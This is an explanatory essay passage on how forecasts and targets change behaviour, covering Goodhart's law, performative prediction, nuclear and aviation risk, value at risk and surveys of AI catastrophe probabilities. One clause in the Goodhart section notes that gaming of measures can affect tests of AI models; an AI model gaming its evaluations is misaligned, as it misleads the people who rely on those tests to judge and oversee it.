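In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith studied British data from 1857 to 1987 and American data from 1892 to 1987. They found that the equations linking wages to inflation and unemployment shifted substantially when the behaviour of inflation changed. The two largest shifts coincided with the end of the classical gold standard in 1914 and the breakdown of the post-war system of fixed exchange rates in the late 1960s.

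Some economic relationships adjust to a new policy much faster than others. The US Federal Reserve, under Paul Volcker, began a severe campaign against inflation in October 1979. Blanchard's *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation* found that the campaign had a substantial direct effect on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates, but little on the relation between inflation and unemployment, at least until 1982. Bond traders can react to a new policy the same day, while firms and unions may be tied to wage contracts for years. Unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982. A modeller who had assumed that the old relation between inflation and unemployment would hold for a few years would have done better than one who expected everybody to adjust at once.

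### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made a similar observation about monetary policy in 1975. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that Goodhart meant genuine regularities, which fail because they depended on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

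In the 1970s the Bank of England penalised banks whose deposits grew too fast, so the banks arranged some of their lending in forms that sterling M3, the official measure of the money supply, left out. In 1980 the government ended the penalties and set a target of 7 to 11 per cent for growth in sterling M3. The lending returned to the banks' books, and sterling M3 grew by nearly 20 per cent. A policymaker who trusted the old link between money and prices would have expected high inflation, but inflation fell from 18 per cent in 1980 to under 5 per cent in 1983.

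The American psychologist Donald Campbell warned that the more officials rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and distort the activity it was meant to monitor. Wikipedia's *Goodhart's law* cites an argument that Campbell probably preceded Goodhart, since versions of Campbell's law date from 1969. In one well-documented case, the Atlanta school district set targets for test scores, and principals who missed them could lose their jobs. In 2011 state investigators reported that 178 teachers and principals had taken part in cheating on the 2009 tests, in many cases by correcting pupils' answers.

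Some targets succeed despite cheating. In the early 2000s the British government told English ambulance services to reach 75 per cent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, and some services recorded suspiciously many arrivals just inside the limit. English hospitals also had waiting-time targets, with penalties for managers who missed them. Managers can usually fake an arrival time more easily than they can hide a patient still waiting for an operation. The economist Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which did not have the same regime, and found that the hospital targets had reduced long waits.

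A measure can also fail when nobody cheats. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways this can happen, including luck. Suppose a school's test score is the sum of its quality and chance, which vary equally. A school that scores 10 points above average is then likely to be only about 5 points better than average, so a ministry that picks the top scorers will be disappointed even if every teacher is honest. A relationship may also break down outside the range of past data. Or the measure and the goal may share a cause, so that forcing up the measure does not improve the goal. Only gaming, which can also affect tests of AI models, depends on people's responses to the rule. More data would reduce the error from luck but would not prevent gaming, so a manager needs to know which kind of failure has occurred.

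### Performative prediction

Machine learning has made the problem more common, because organisations now act on millions of software predictions about individuals. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions "performative" when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. Its example is a bank that charges a higher interest rate to applicants whom its model rates as risky. The higher rate makes repayment harder, so more of them default.

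In their framework, *θ* stands for the settings of the model, and *D*(*θ*) for the data that the world produces once an organisation starts using it. The loss *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*) is the model's error on one case *Z*, and 𝔼 is the average over cases. They define two ways for a model to be good:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

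A stable model has the smallest error of any model on the data that its own use produces, so the bank's records give it no reason to change the model. An optimal model has the smallest error when each model is tested on the data that its own use would produce.

One of their examples, a biased coin, shows the difference if we turn it into a loan. Suppose 70 per cent of a risky group would default at the ordinary interest rate, and every percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50 adds a fifth of a point to the true rate. A safer group is the mirror image, with 30 per cent defaulting at the ordinary rate. The bank first forecasts 70 per cent for the risky group, and 74 per cent default. It retrains the model to forecast 74 per cent, and 74.8 per cent default. With more retraining, the forecast soon settles at 75 per cent, where the model is stable because forecast and outcome agree.

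| Model | Forecast for the risky group | Actual defaults | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model exaggerates the risk and gets a slightly better score. Its forecasts push more of the risky group and fewer of the safe group into default, which makes both groups easier to predict. The Brier score rewards honest forecasts only if they don't affect the outcome, so a bank that judged its software only by accuracy could end up favouring software that scores better because it harms borrowers.

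Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data change only slightly when the model changes, and if the loss function is smooth and curves steeply enough. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Similarly, the health ministry's trial and error failed when people responded too strongly.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it. The bank's records would show 75 per cent of the risky group defaulting, exactly as forecast, with no sign that some would have repaid at a lower rate. They also distinguish learning, in which a company gets better at predicting people as they are, from steering, in which it changes people so that they are easier to predict. Steering matters more when a company is powerful, because a dominant platform's users may have no alternative, whereas a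 small lender's customers can borrow elsewhere.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews recent work on more realistic cases, such as competing mortgage lenders and several models that influence each other, and on estimating the effect of predictions without a randomised experiment. Better estimates would be especially useful to regulators, because most of the theory assumes the response to a prediction is known, while in practice someone has to measure it.

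Organisations sometimes predict an outcome so that they can prevent it. Wisconsin's schools use software to identify pupils at risk of dropping out, so that staff can help them. Perdomo and three other researchers evaluated almost a decade of its data in 2023. The software ranked pupils accurately by risk, and it may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but it may also have had no effect. An accurate forecast is of little use if the school does not know how to help. If the help works, fewer of the pupils identified will drop out, and the forecast will look less accurate.

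### Managing the reaction

Some institutions manage reflexive systems well because they plan for people's responses. Central banks learned to do this from their experience in the 1970s. Since New Zealand adopted an inflation target in 1990, central banks in many other countries have announced one, often 2 per cent, and promised to raise interest rates whenever inflation looks likely to stay above it. If firms and unions believe the promise, they set prices and wages accordingly, which keeps inflation near the target. The announcement is a deliberate self-fulfilling prophecy, backed by interest rates. It also avoids some of the trouble with sterling M3, because the bank targets inflation itself instead of a proxy.

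The policy had a hard test after the pandemic. American inflation reached 9 per cent in June 2022, and the Federal Reserve had badly underestimated it. The bank mostly regained control within a year, as inflation fell to 3 per cent while unemployment stayed below 4 per cent. Surveys had shown little change in people's long-run inflation expectations, which supports the central banks' theory. Supply shortages were also easing, so stable expectations may explain only part of the fall.

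Auction designers go further and write the rules of the market. A government that sells radio licences doesn't know what they are worth to telephone companies, and the companies have good reason not to tell it. One answer is to make the winner pay the second-highest bid. A company's own bid then decides whether it wins but not what it pays, so its best strategy is to bid what the licence is worth to it. New Zealand tried this in 1990, and one firm that bid NZ$100,000 paid only NZ$6, the second-highest bid. The theory of honest bidding was sound, but the officials had set no minimum price and attracted too few competitors.

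Later auction designers paid more attention to competition. In 2000 Britain had four established mobile operators and sold five licences, one of which was reserved for a newcomer, so new companies had a reason to bid. The auction raised £22.5 billion. The Netherlands also sold five licences that year, but it already had five operators, which discouraged almost all newcomers from bidding, and it raised only about a quarter as much per person. American officials had meanwhile found that some bidders were using the last digits of their bids to signal which licences they wanted rivals to leave alone, so they limited bidders to a fixed set of amounts.

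These cases suggest that the approach works better when policymakers can test their rules or correct them quickly. An auction has a few bidders who want roughly the same thing, and its designers can test the rules in a laboratory first. A central bank gets new price data every month and can change its interest rate several times a year, so it can correct a wrong guess about people's responses before the mistake does much harm. Neither needs to predict any one person's behaviour. The health ministry has a harder task because its forecast depends on how far millions of people trust it, and it may see only one or two waves a year from which to learn. The auctioneer and the central banker can also change people's incentives directly, while a forecaster can only publish a number.

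Deposit insurance gives depositors little reason to join a queue even if they believe the rumour, because the government guarantees their savings. Biggs cites an estimate that insurance schemes in some American states in the 1920s halved the number of banks that suspended withdrawals because of runs, although runs caused only a small share of all suspensions. But insurance also meant that depositors no longer had to check whether their bank was safe, and owners could gamble with money that the government had guaranteed. This contributed to the collapse of more than a thousand American savings and loan associations in the 1980s and early 1990s, which cost taxpayers over $120 billion.

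## Calculated risk: nuclear power, aviation, ozone and finance

Engineers can test pumps and valves, count the failures and calculate how often a machine will break. Unlike bank depositors, these parts do not change their behaviour in response to forecasts, so expert risk management should be most likely to work for machines. It has worked very well for airliners but less well for nuclear reactors. It also succeeded in protecting the ozone layer despite poor forecasts, but failed in banking even though the forecasts had looked excellent.

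### How engineers calculate the chance of a meltdown

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown because fragments of split uranium continue to decay. If every source of cooling fails, the fuel melts and may release radioactivity. Core melts are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency from experience with one type of reactor, so they use probabilistic risk assessment, which builds the estimate from the failures of individual parts.

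An event tree starts with one fault, such as the loss of outside electricity, and splits at each safety system into a branch where the system works and a branch where it fails. Each path ends in a safe shutdown or a core melt. To find out how often a safety system fails, engineers draw a fault tree, which works backwards from the system to the parts and human errors that could disable it. The chance of a path is the product of the chances along it:

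$$P(\text{melt}) = P(A)\times P(B \mid A)\times P(C \mid A, B)$$

Here *A* is the first fault, *B* and *C* are the failures of two safety systems, and the bar means "given that". The conditions matter because whatever caused *A* may also have damaged *B* and *C*.

Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once in ten years and has three backup pumps, any one of which is enough. Each pump fails one time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail one time in a million, and the core melts once in 10 million years. But suppose 5 per cent of pump failures have a cause that disables all three, such as a flood or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. The chance of losing all three is then about 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000, and the core melts once in 20,000 years. A fourth pump would reduce the first estimate a hundredfold but barely change the second.

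Early assessors of nuclear risk made the mistake of multiplying the failure probabilities of separate subsystems as if the failures were independent. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) cites a 1966 claim by General Electric that its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe each year, because each of three major subsystems would fail only once a century.

Analysts can use the same trees to estimate damage. *The risk of a major nuclear accident* (Lévêque, 2013) describes a European study that put the chance of a core melt at 5 in 100,000 per reactor per year. If the core melted, there was an 80 per cent chance that the containment building would hold, limiting the damage to €431 million, and a 20 per cent chance of a release costing €83 billion. The average is about €17 billion per melt. Multiplying this by the chance of a melt gives an expected loss,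 the same kind of figure that Van Dantzig calculated for a polder, of roughly €850,000 a year for each reactor, or 10 cents per megawatt-hour.

### The Rasmussen report and Three Mile Island

According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a government laboratory estimated in 1957 that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The laboratory could not calculate the probability of such an accident, so it polled experts. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to direct a calculation of the risk. Sixty people worked on it for three years.

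The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report. It put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year across the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by 1980. The team gave this figure an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. The study's summary gave a reactor accident that killed 1,000 people the same chance as a meteor strike that did so, one in a million per year.

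The Commission then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that the team had understated the uncertainty, partly because it had treated common causes of failure inadequately. Rasmussen's team had also studied only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. Lewis's group thought any such estimate would always be open to doubt, because nobody can prove that an event tree contains every possible accident. They still called the method sound and wanted the Commission to use it more.

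Lewis and colleagues gave the example of a fire in March 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which a worker started with a candle while looking for air leaks. The fire burned through cables serving several supposedly independent safety systems. After five and a half hours the last four relief valves stopped working because they had run out of compressed air. The Rasmussen team treated the time of this failure as random and calculated a 63 per cent chance that it would have happened sooner. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the same formula would give a car that had gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol roughly a one in seven chance of going 500 miles on the next.

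In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the report's summary. Two months later a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel led the operators to believe the valve had closed, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held and little radioactivity escaped.

The accident supported the Rasmussen team's method more than its estimate of one in 20,000. The team had concluded that small leaks and human error were important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator was giving these risks too little attention. The Commission now combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement.

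### Chernobyl, Fukushima and the dispute over counting

The Rasmussen report did not cover Chernobyl's type of reactor, which could surge in power when its cooling water boiled. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, during a test for which operators had disabled safety systems.

Fukushima was a common-cause failure. The designers had planned for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, but on 11 March 2011 a wave more than 10 metres high disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators, and three reactors melted down. Raju calculates that if the generators failed independently, each with a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, the chance of 12 failing together would be about one in 100 billion. Lévêque reports that official modelling had put the yearly chance of an earthquake above magnitude 8 at less than one in 50,000, although historians had identified six on that coast since 869, about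 one every 190 years.

After Fukushima several researchers compared the calculated frequency of core melts with the record. The answer depends on which reactors and accidents they count:

| What counts | Core melts | Reactor-years | Reactor-years per melt |
|---|---|---|---|
| American light-water reactors, the type Rasmussen studied | 1 | about 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3, or 5 if each Fukushima reactor counts | up to 15,000 | 3,000–5,000 |
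| All significant melting at commercial reactors | 8 | 15,247 | 1,900 |
| All melting at reactors connected to a grid, including early experimental ones | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 |

Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, use the second count. They would have expected about one core melt at the usual calculated frequency of one per 10,000 reactor-years or lower, though they warn that the numbers are too small for firm conclusions. Raju uses the third count and Lévêque the fourth. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign that the industry had learned from its accidents.

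Defenders of the Rasmussen report prefer narrower comparisons. The 1981 paper *WASH-1400* examines light-water reactors alone, then with the US Navy's reactors added, to argue that the report could not have underestimated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* judged Rasmussen's figure most likely 12 times too high and its error bars too small by a factor of 13. The industry's side therefore agreed with Lewis about the error bars.

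Rasmussen's figure of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years is still possible for the reactors he studied. The core melt at Three Mile Island came after American light-water reactors had run for some 400 reactor-years, when his figure implied only a 2 per cent chance of such an accident. Over 5,000 reactor-years, however, it implies a 22 per cent chance of at least one. One accident in 5,000 reactor-years is compatible with any true rate from about one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. The worldwide record, however, does rule out the lower calculated figures, such as one in 100,000.

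Raju also rejects manufacturers' claims that new designs have an accident risk below one in a million per year. He calculates that eight past accidents make such figures almost impossible, even if safety had been improving steadily. But those accidents happened in older reactors, whose calculated risks were much higher, and his model does not allow a new design to be suddenly much safer. His result gives good reason to distrust the method that produced the claims, but it does not show how safe the new reactors are.

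The difference in accident rates is large enough to matter for policy. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, calculate that 400 reactors would have a major accident every 25 years on average at a rate of one in 10,000 per reactor per year, but every 2,500 years at one in a million.

Damage is even harder to predict than frequency. Using a list of 99 nuclear incidents, Sornette and colleagues found that the rate of incidents fell by about 70 per cent after Chernobyl, but the proportion that became very costly did not change. The losses had a fat tail with an exponent of about 0.7, so low that past losses give no stable average. They explain the fat tail by a cascade. If one incident in five reaches the next stage, and each stage multiplies the damage by ten, damage grows faster than probability falls, so the rarest accidents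 dominate the total.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that better calculation would not solve the problem. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he began after Three Mile Island, he classified technologies by how complex and how tightly coupled they were. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so quickly that nobody has time to intervene. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into a disaster. Extra safety devices add parts that can interact, and the valve that stuck at Three Mile Island was itself a safety device.

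He also saw a conflict in how to run such systems, because unexpected interactions call for operators who can use their own judgement, while tight coupling calls for strict central rules. He thought society should abandon nuclear power because the possible harm was so great.

A group at Berkeley replied by studying organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Their crews rehearsed constantly, reported their own mistakes, and let the person who knew most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the American nuclear arsenal to compare the two theories and found more support for Perrow's. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a suspected intruder, probably a bear, and set off alarms at other bases. At a base in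 Wisconsin the wrong alarm sounded, and nuclear-armed fighters were about to take off when an officer stopped them.

Perrow's theory has two weaknesses. It gives no accident rate, so a long run without accidents never counts against it. And many accidents followed a warning that somebody could have acted on. In 1977, the same kind of valve that later stuck open at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators made the same mistake, but the reactor was at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer asked for new instructions to operators, but his company never sent them to Three Mile Island. Such a failure to pass on a warning is much easier to fix than complexity.

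### Airliners

Perrow counted airliners as complex and tightly coupled too, yet flying has become far safer. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague calculated that a passenger boarding a commercial flight anywhere in the world had a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying in an accident or attack in 1968–77 and a 1 in 13.7 million chance in 2018–22, a nearly fortyfold drop.

Airlines and regulators achieved much of this by investigating crashes one at a time. An international agreement from 1951 asks governments to investigate to prevent accidents, without assigning blame. After two Comet jets broke up in 1954, British engineers put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked from fatigue. In December 1974 an airliner descending towards Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Regulators then ordered large airliners to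 carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground.

The investigators also learned that another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks before. That airline had warned only its own pilots. In 1976 NASA therefore started a confidential system in which pilots could report mistakes with some protection from punishment. American nuclear operators set up a similar exchange only after the accident at Three Mile Island. In 1978 a plane crashed in Oregon after running out of fuel while its captain worried about the landing gear. The crash led airlines to train junior crew to challenge their captains.

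Better engines, simulators and navigation also made flying safer. But particular kinds of crash became rarer after investigators had explained them, which is hard to attribute to general progress.

Aircraft makers also calculate risks, and they make the same mistakes as reactor engineers. Boeing assumed that pilots of its 737 MAX would react within seconds if software wrongly pushed the nose down, and it let the software rely on a single sensor. After the first crash, in October 2018, the American regulator projected about 15 more over the fleet's lifetime without a fix, but let the aircraft keep flying. A second crash followed within five months. The two crashes killed 346 people. But daily flights exposed the fault within two years of the aircraft entering service, and regulators grounded the fleet until Boeing corrected it.

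### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Their chemistry was broadly right, but forecasts of the damage kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual ozone loss at about 7 per cent in 1976, 16 per cent in 1979, 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984.

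In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly 40 per cent. No model had predicted this, because none included reactions on ice crystals in polar clouds. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but software had flagged them as probable errors and scientists were still checking them.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The negotiators left the Antarctic ozone hole out of their formal case because nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it, although the hole probably made them more willing to act. Forecasts helped by identifying the right chemicals and showing that the damage would last for decades. Their exact figures mattered much less, and the 50 per cent cut was a political compromise.

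The treaty's provision for revision was more important. Panels of scientists and engineers report at least every four years, and governments can tighten existing limits without negotiating a new treaty. By 1992 rich countries had agreed to end nearly all CFC production by 1996. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund paid poorer countries' costs of complying. Production has fallen by about 99 per cent, and a 2022 assessment projected that the Antarctic ozone layer would recover by about 2066. When scientists detected unexpected emissions of one CFC in 2018, they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and those extra emissions soon stopped.

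### Value at risk

Banks adopted a much more precise method. Value at risk (VaR) is a loss that a set of investments should exceed on only a small share of days, usually 1 per cent. If daily returns follow a normal distribution,

$$\text{VaR}_{99\%} = 2.33\,\sigma V$$

where *V* is the value of the investments and *σ* the standard deviation of their daily returns. For $1 billion of shares with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, VaR is about $23 million, and the bank should lose more than that on two or three trading days a year. J.P. Morgan published its method in 1994, and from 1996 international rules let banks use their own VaR models to decide how much capital to hold against trading losses.

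The models were good on ordinary days, even cautious. Berkowitz and O'Brien found in a 2002 study of six large American banks that losses exceeded VaR less often than expected, but that the days when they did came in clusters, mostly during the Russian debt crisis of 1998. The Swiss bank UBS recorded no such days for years and then 29 in 2007, when it should have had two or three. It wrote down more than $18 billion on American mortgages that year. Goldman Sachs's finance chief said the bank had seen price moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. Under a normal distribution, the expected number of such days in the lifetime of the universe is far below one.

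The fault was partly in the data, since a few calm years contain little information about a crash. VaR also doesn't measure how bad the worst days will be. A trader who sells insurance that will cost $100 million on one day in 200 adds nothing to a 99 per cent VaR, because the loss is too rare to count. Reflexivity makes this worse. When prices start to swing, every bank's VaR rises, and the banks all sell at once to bring it down, which makes prices swing more. Jón Daníelsson and colleagues at the London School of Economics had warned regulators of this in 2001.

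Bad VaR models let banks hold very little capital against the mortgage securities that ruined them. The models were only one cause of the crisis, because banks such as Lehman Brothers had also borrowed too much for too short a time. Regulators have since decided to replace VaR with the average loss on the worst days, which does count the trader's $100 million.

### Comparing the cases

| | Airliners | Ozone layer | Reactors | Bank trading |
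|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Tens of millions of flights a year | Yearly measurements, slow recovery | A core melt every decade or so | Daily, but misleading in calm years |
| Stability of the hazard | Aircraft change slowly | Fixed chemistry | Fixed physics, very different sites | Changes as traders react |
| Who has to act | A few makers, hundreds of airlines | A few large producers, then most governments | Operators in about 30 countries | Thousands of firms |
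| Substitutes | Safer aircraft and procedures | New gases at moderate cost | Other power stations | Simpler, less profitable investments |
| Incentives | Crashes frighten customers away | Producers can sell the replacements | Public bears part of the loss | Bonuses arrive before losses |

Frequent feedback helped the airlines, but banks had it every day and still failed, while governments protected the ozone layer with very slow feedback. Feedback seems to help only when ordinary days resemble the bad ones. Airlines can learn how a crash could happen from a pilot's near miss, but banks can learn almost nothing about a panic from a quiet day.

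Incentives fit all four cases better, though the nuclear evidence is indirect. When India passed a law in 2010 that exposed reactor suppliers to some liability, foreign suppliers refused to sign contracts. Raju calculates that, at the claimed accident rate of one in 10 million, insuring the full amount would cost about 2,500 rupees a year, then around $40. He concludes that the industry does not believe its own figures. He acknowledges that suppliers might also fear that an Indian government would ignore the legal limit after a disaster, but by their own figures even that risk would be cheap to insure.

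Four cases are too few to show which of the five conditions matters, because several explanations would fit them equally well. The outcomes were also known before the conditions were listed, so it is easy to describe the successes as if they had been inevitable. Nuclear power is judged a weak case because of its forecasts, although even with Chernobyl it has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal.

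The cases can refute general claims, since one counterexample is enough. Airliners show that a complex, tightly coupled technology can become very safe. The ozone layer shows that governments can manage a global hazard without accurate forecasts. Bank trading shows that a model can be right nearly every day for years and still be useless for its purpose.

Climate change is a closer comparison for the ozone treaty because many of the same governments copied its design, adopting a general convention in 1992 and binding limits later. The climate forecasts were better than the ozone forecasts had been. But fossil fuels powered most of the world economy, substitutes were expensive at first, and few coal and oil companies could expect to profit from the switch. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60 per cent since the convention.

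## Probabilities for catastrophes that have never happened

Reactor engineers had seen too few core melts to work out their probability by counting them, but they could test pumps and valves and calculate it from how often those parts failed. Nobody can do this for a catastrophe caused by AI, yet people often give probabilities for one. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has called 10 per cent "not unreasonable", though Harford notes that Hinton also said nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

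### Where a probability can come from

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish three sources of probabilities. One is frequency, which Knight's insurers rely on. A car insurer's estimate might change by 20 per cent if the insurer counted accidents among a different group of drivers, but it would still be accurate enough for setting premiums.

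Probabilities can also come from a model that people have good reason to trust. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that ended civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin farming worldwide.

The remaining source is judgement, where a person weighs what he knows and names a number. Hubinger's 10 per cent is of this kind.

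Frequencies are hard to use for new events because of the reference-class problem. Any event belongs to many groups of similar events, and the frequency depends on which group the forecaster picks. Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments identified the superforecasters, gives the example of Greece leaving the euro. A forecaster in 2015 could have grouped it with failed negotiations, with withdrawals from international agreements or with forced currency conversions.

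To estimate the risk from AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) combined such classes in different ways to estimate the chance that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, causes human extinction by 2070. The estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He still thought they gave a reason for concern that did not rest on speculation. *Forecasting AI Overview* defends starting from historical catastrophes, as good forecasters usually start from past cases, but here the estimate depends almost entirely on which classes are chosen.

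### The main estimates

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, was the most careful attempt so far to get forecasters to agree on the risk of extinction. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent, and three-quarters of them said 1 per cent or less.

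Few participants changed their minds, although FRI paid them for persuading others. According to Longterm Wiki, which carries FRI's announcement, people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, so their answers may partly reflect a general outlook. The participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates for every risk, which could mean they had better judgement or just a better sense of the group's opinion.

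*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about the risk. The worried participants, all subject experts, gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. The two sides worked together to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their beliefs, which is a sensible way to make the dispute testable.

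In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel about a smaller catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports separate estimates for slow and rapid progress in AI up to 2030. The median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent with slow progress and 10 per cent with rapid progress.

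A panel led by MIT produced much higher figures. The trade publication IDM reports that 272 experts from 37 countries took part in three rounds of a Delphi study in late 2025. In each round, they rated the risks anonymously, saw their peers' reasoning and revised their answers. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. For 18 of 24 types of risk, they put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 10 per cent. Many risk frameworks would normally require safeguards for a chance that high.

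If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 per cent. The risks overlap, so the panel's answers imply a lower figure, but FRI's experts still estimated much less risk. They gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a one in four chance that such an event, if it came at all, would come by 2031. Together, these answers imply a chance of about 15 per cent by 2031, even though the minimum death toll was 20,000 times smaller than the MIT-led panel's. Part of the gap may come from the MIT-led panel's broader definition, which could include losses spread over many incidents.

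The newest estimates come from AI models. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of disasters ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of humanity.

| Forecasters | Event | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
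| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| FRI's expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2050 | 1% (slow progress) or 5% (rapid) |
| Automatic AI Risks Outlook, 2026 | AI kills about 10% of humanity | 2050 | under 5% |
| MIT-led panel, 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | 2030 | over 10% for each of 18 risks |

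The AI forecasters' answer is close to that of FRI's experts, but the agreement is weak confirmation because language models learn from what people write, including published forecasts. FRI's researchers also told Astral Codex Ten that when an AI forecaster is instructed to adopt the views of people who expect very fast progress, it raises all its AI-related estimates without working out the implications.

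### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these figures. Extinction by AI has no usable reference class and no validated model, so the estimates are judgements. A good track record can be a reason to trust a forecaster's judgement, but a record of forecasting elections does not show skill at forecasting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who wants to ban the open release of AI models would therefore have to be able to explain the probability behind the ban.

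They also argue that track records cannot expose people who exaggerate small risks. Suppose forecaster F always knows the true probability, while G knows it too but never says less than *ε*, which is 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G's average Brier score is worse than F's by only

$$\int_0^{\varepsilon}(\varepsilon-p)^2\,dp=\frac{\varepsilon^3}{3}\approx 0.0000003$$

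Luck changes the scores by far more than this. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need to make about a trillion forecasts to have a 95 per cent chance of outscoring G.

The trillion figure is misleading because it comes from comparing average scores over all questions, and most of them are not about rare events. An examiner could instead pick 2,000 questions to which G answers 1 per cent. If G were right, about 20 of the events would happen, but only about ten will, and luck would rarely produce that gap. Testing a forecast of one in a million would still take millions of questions, and someone who is good at forecasting rare storms may be bad at forecasting AI.

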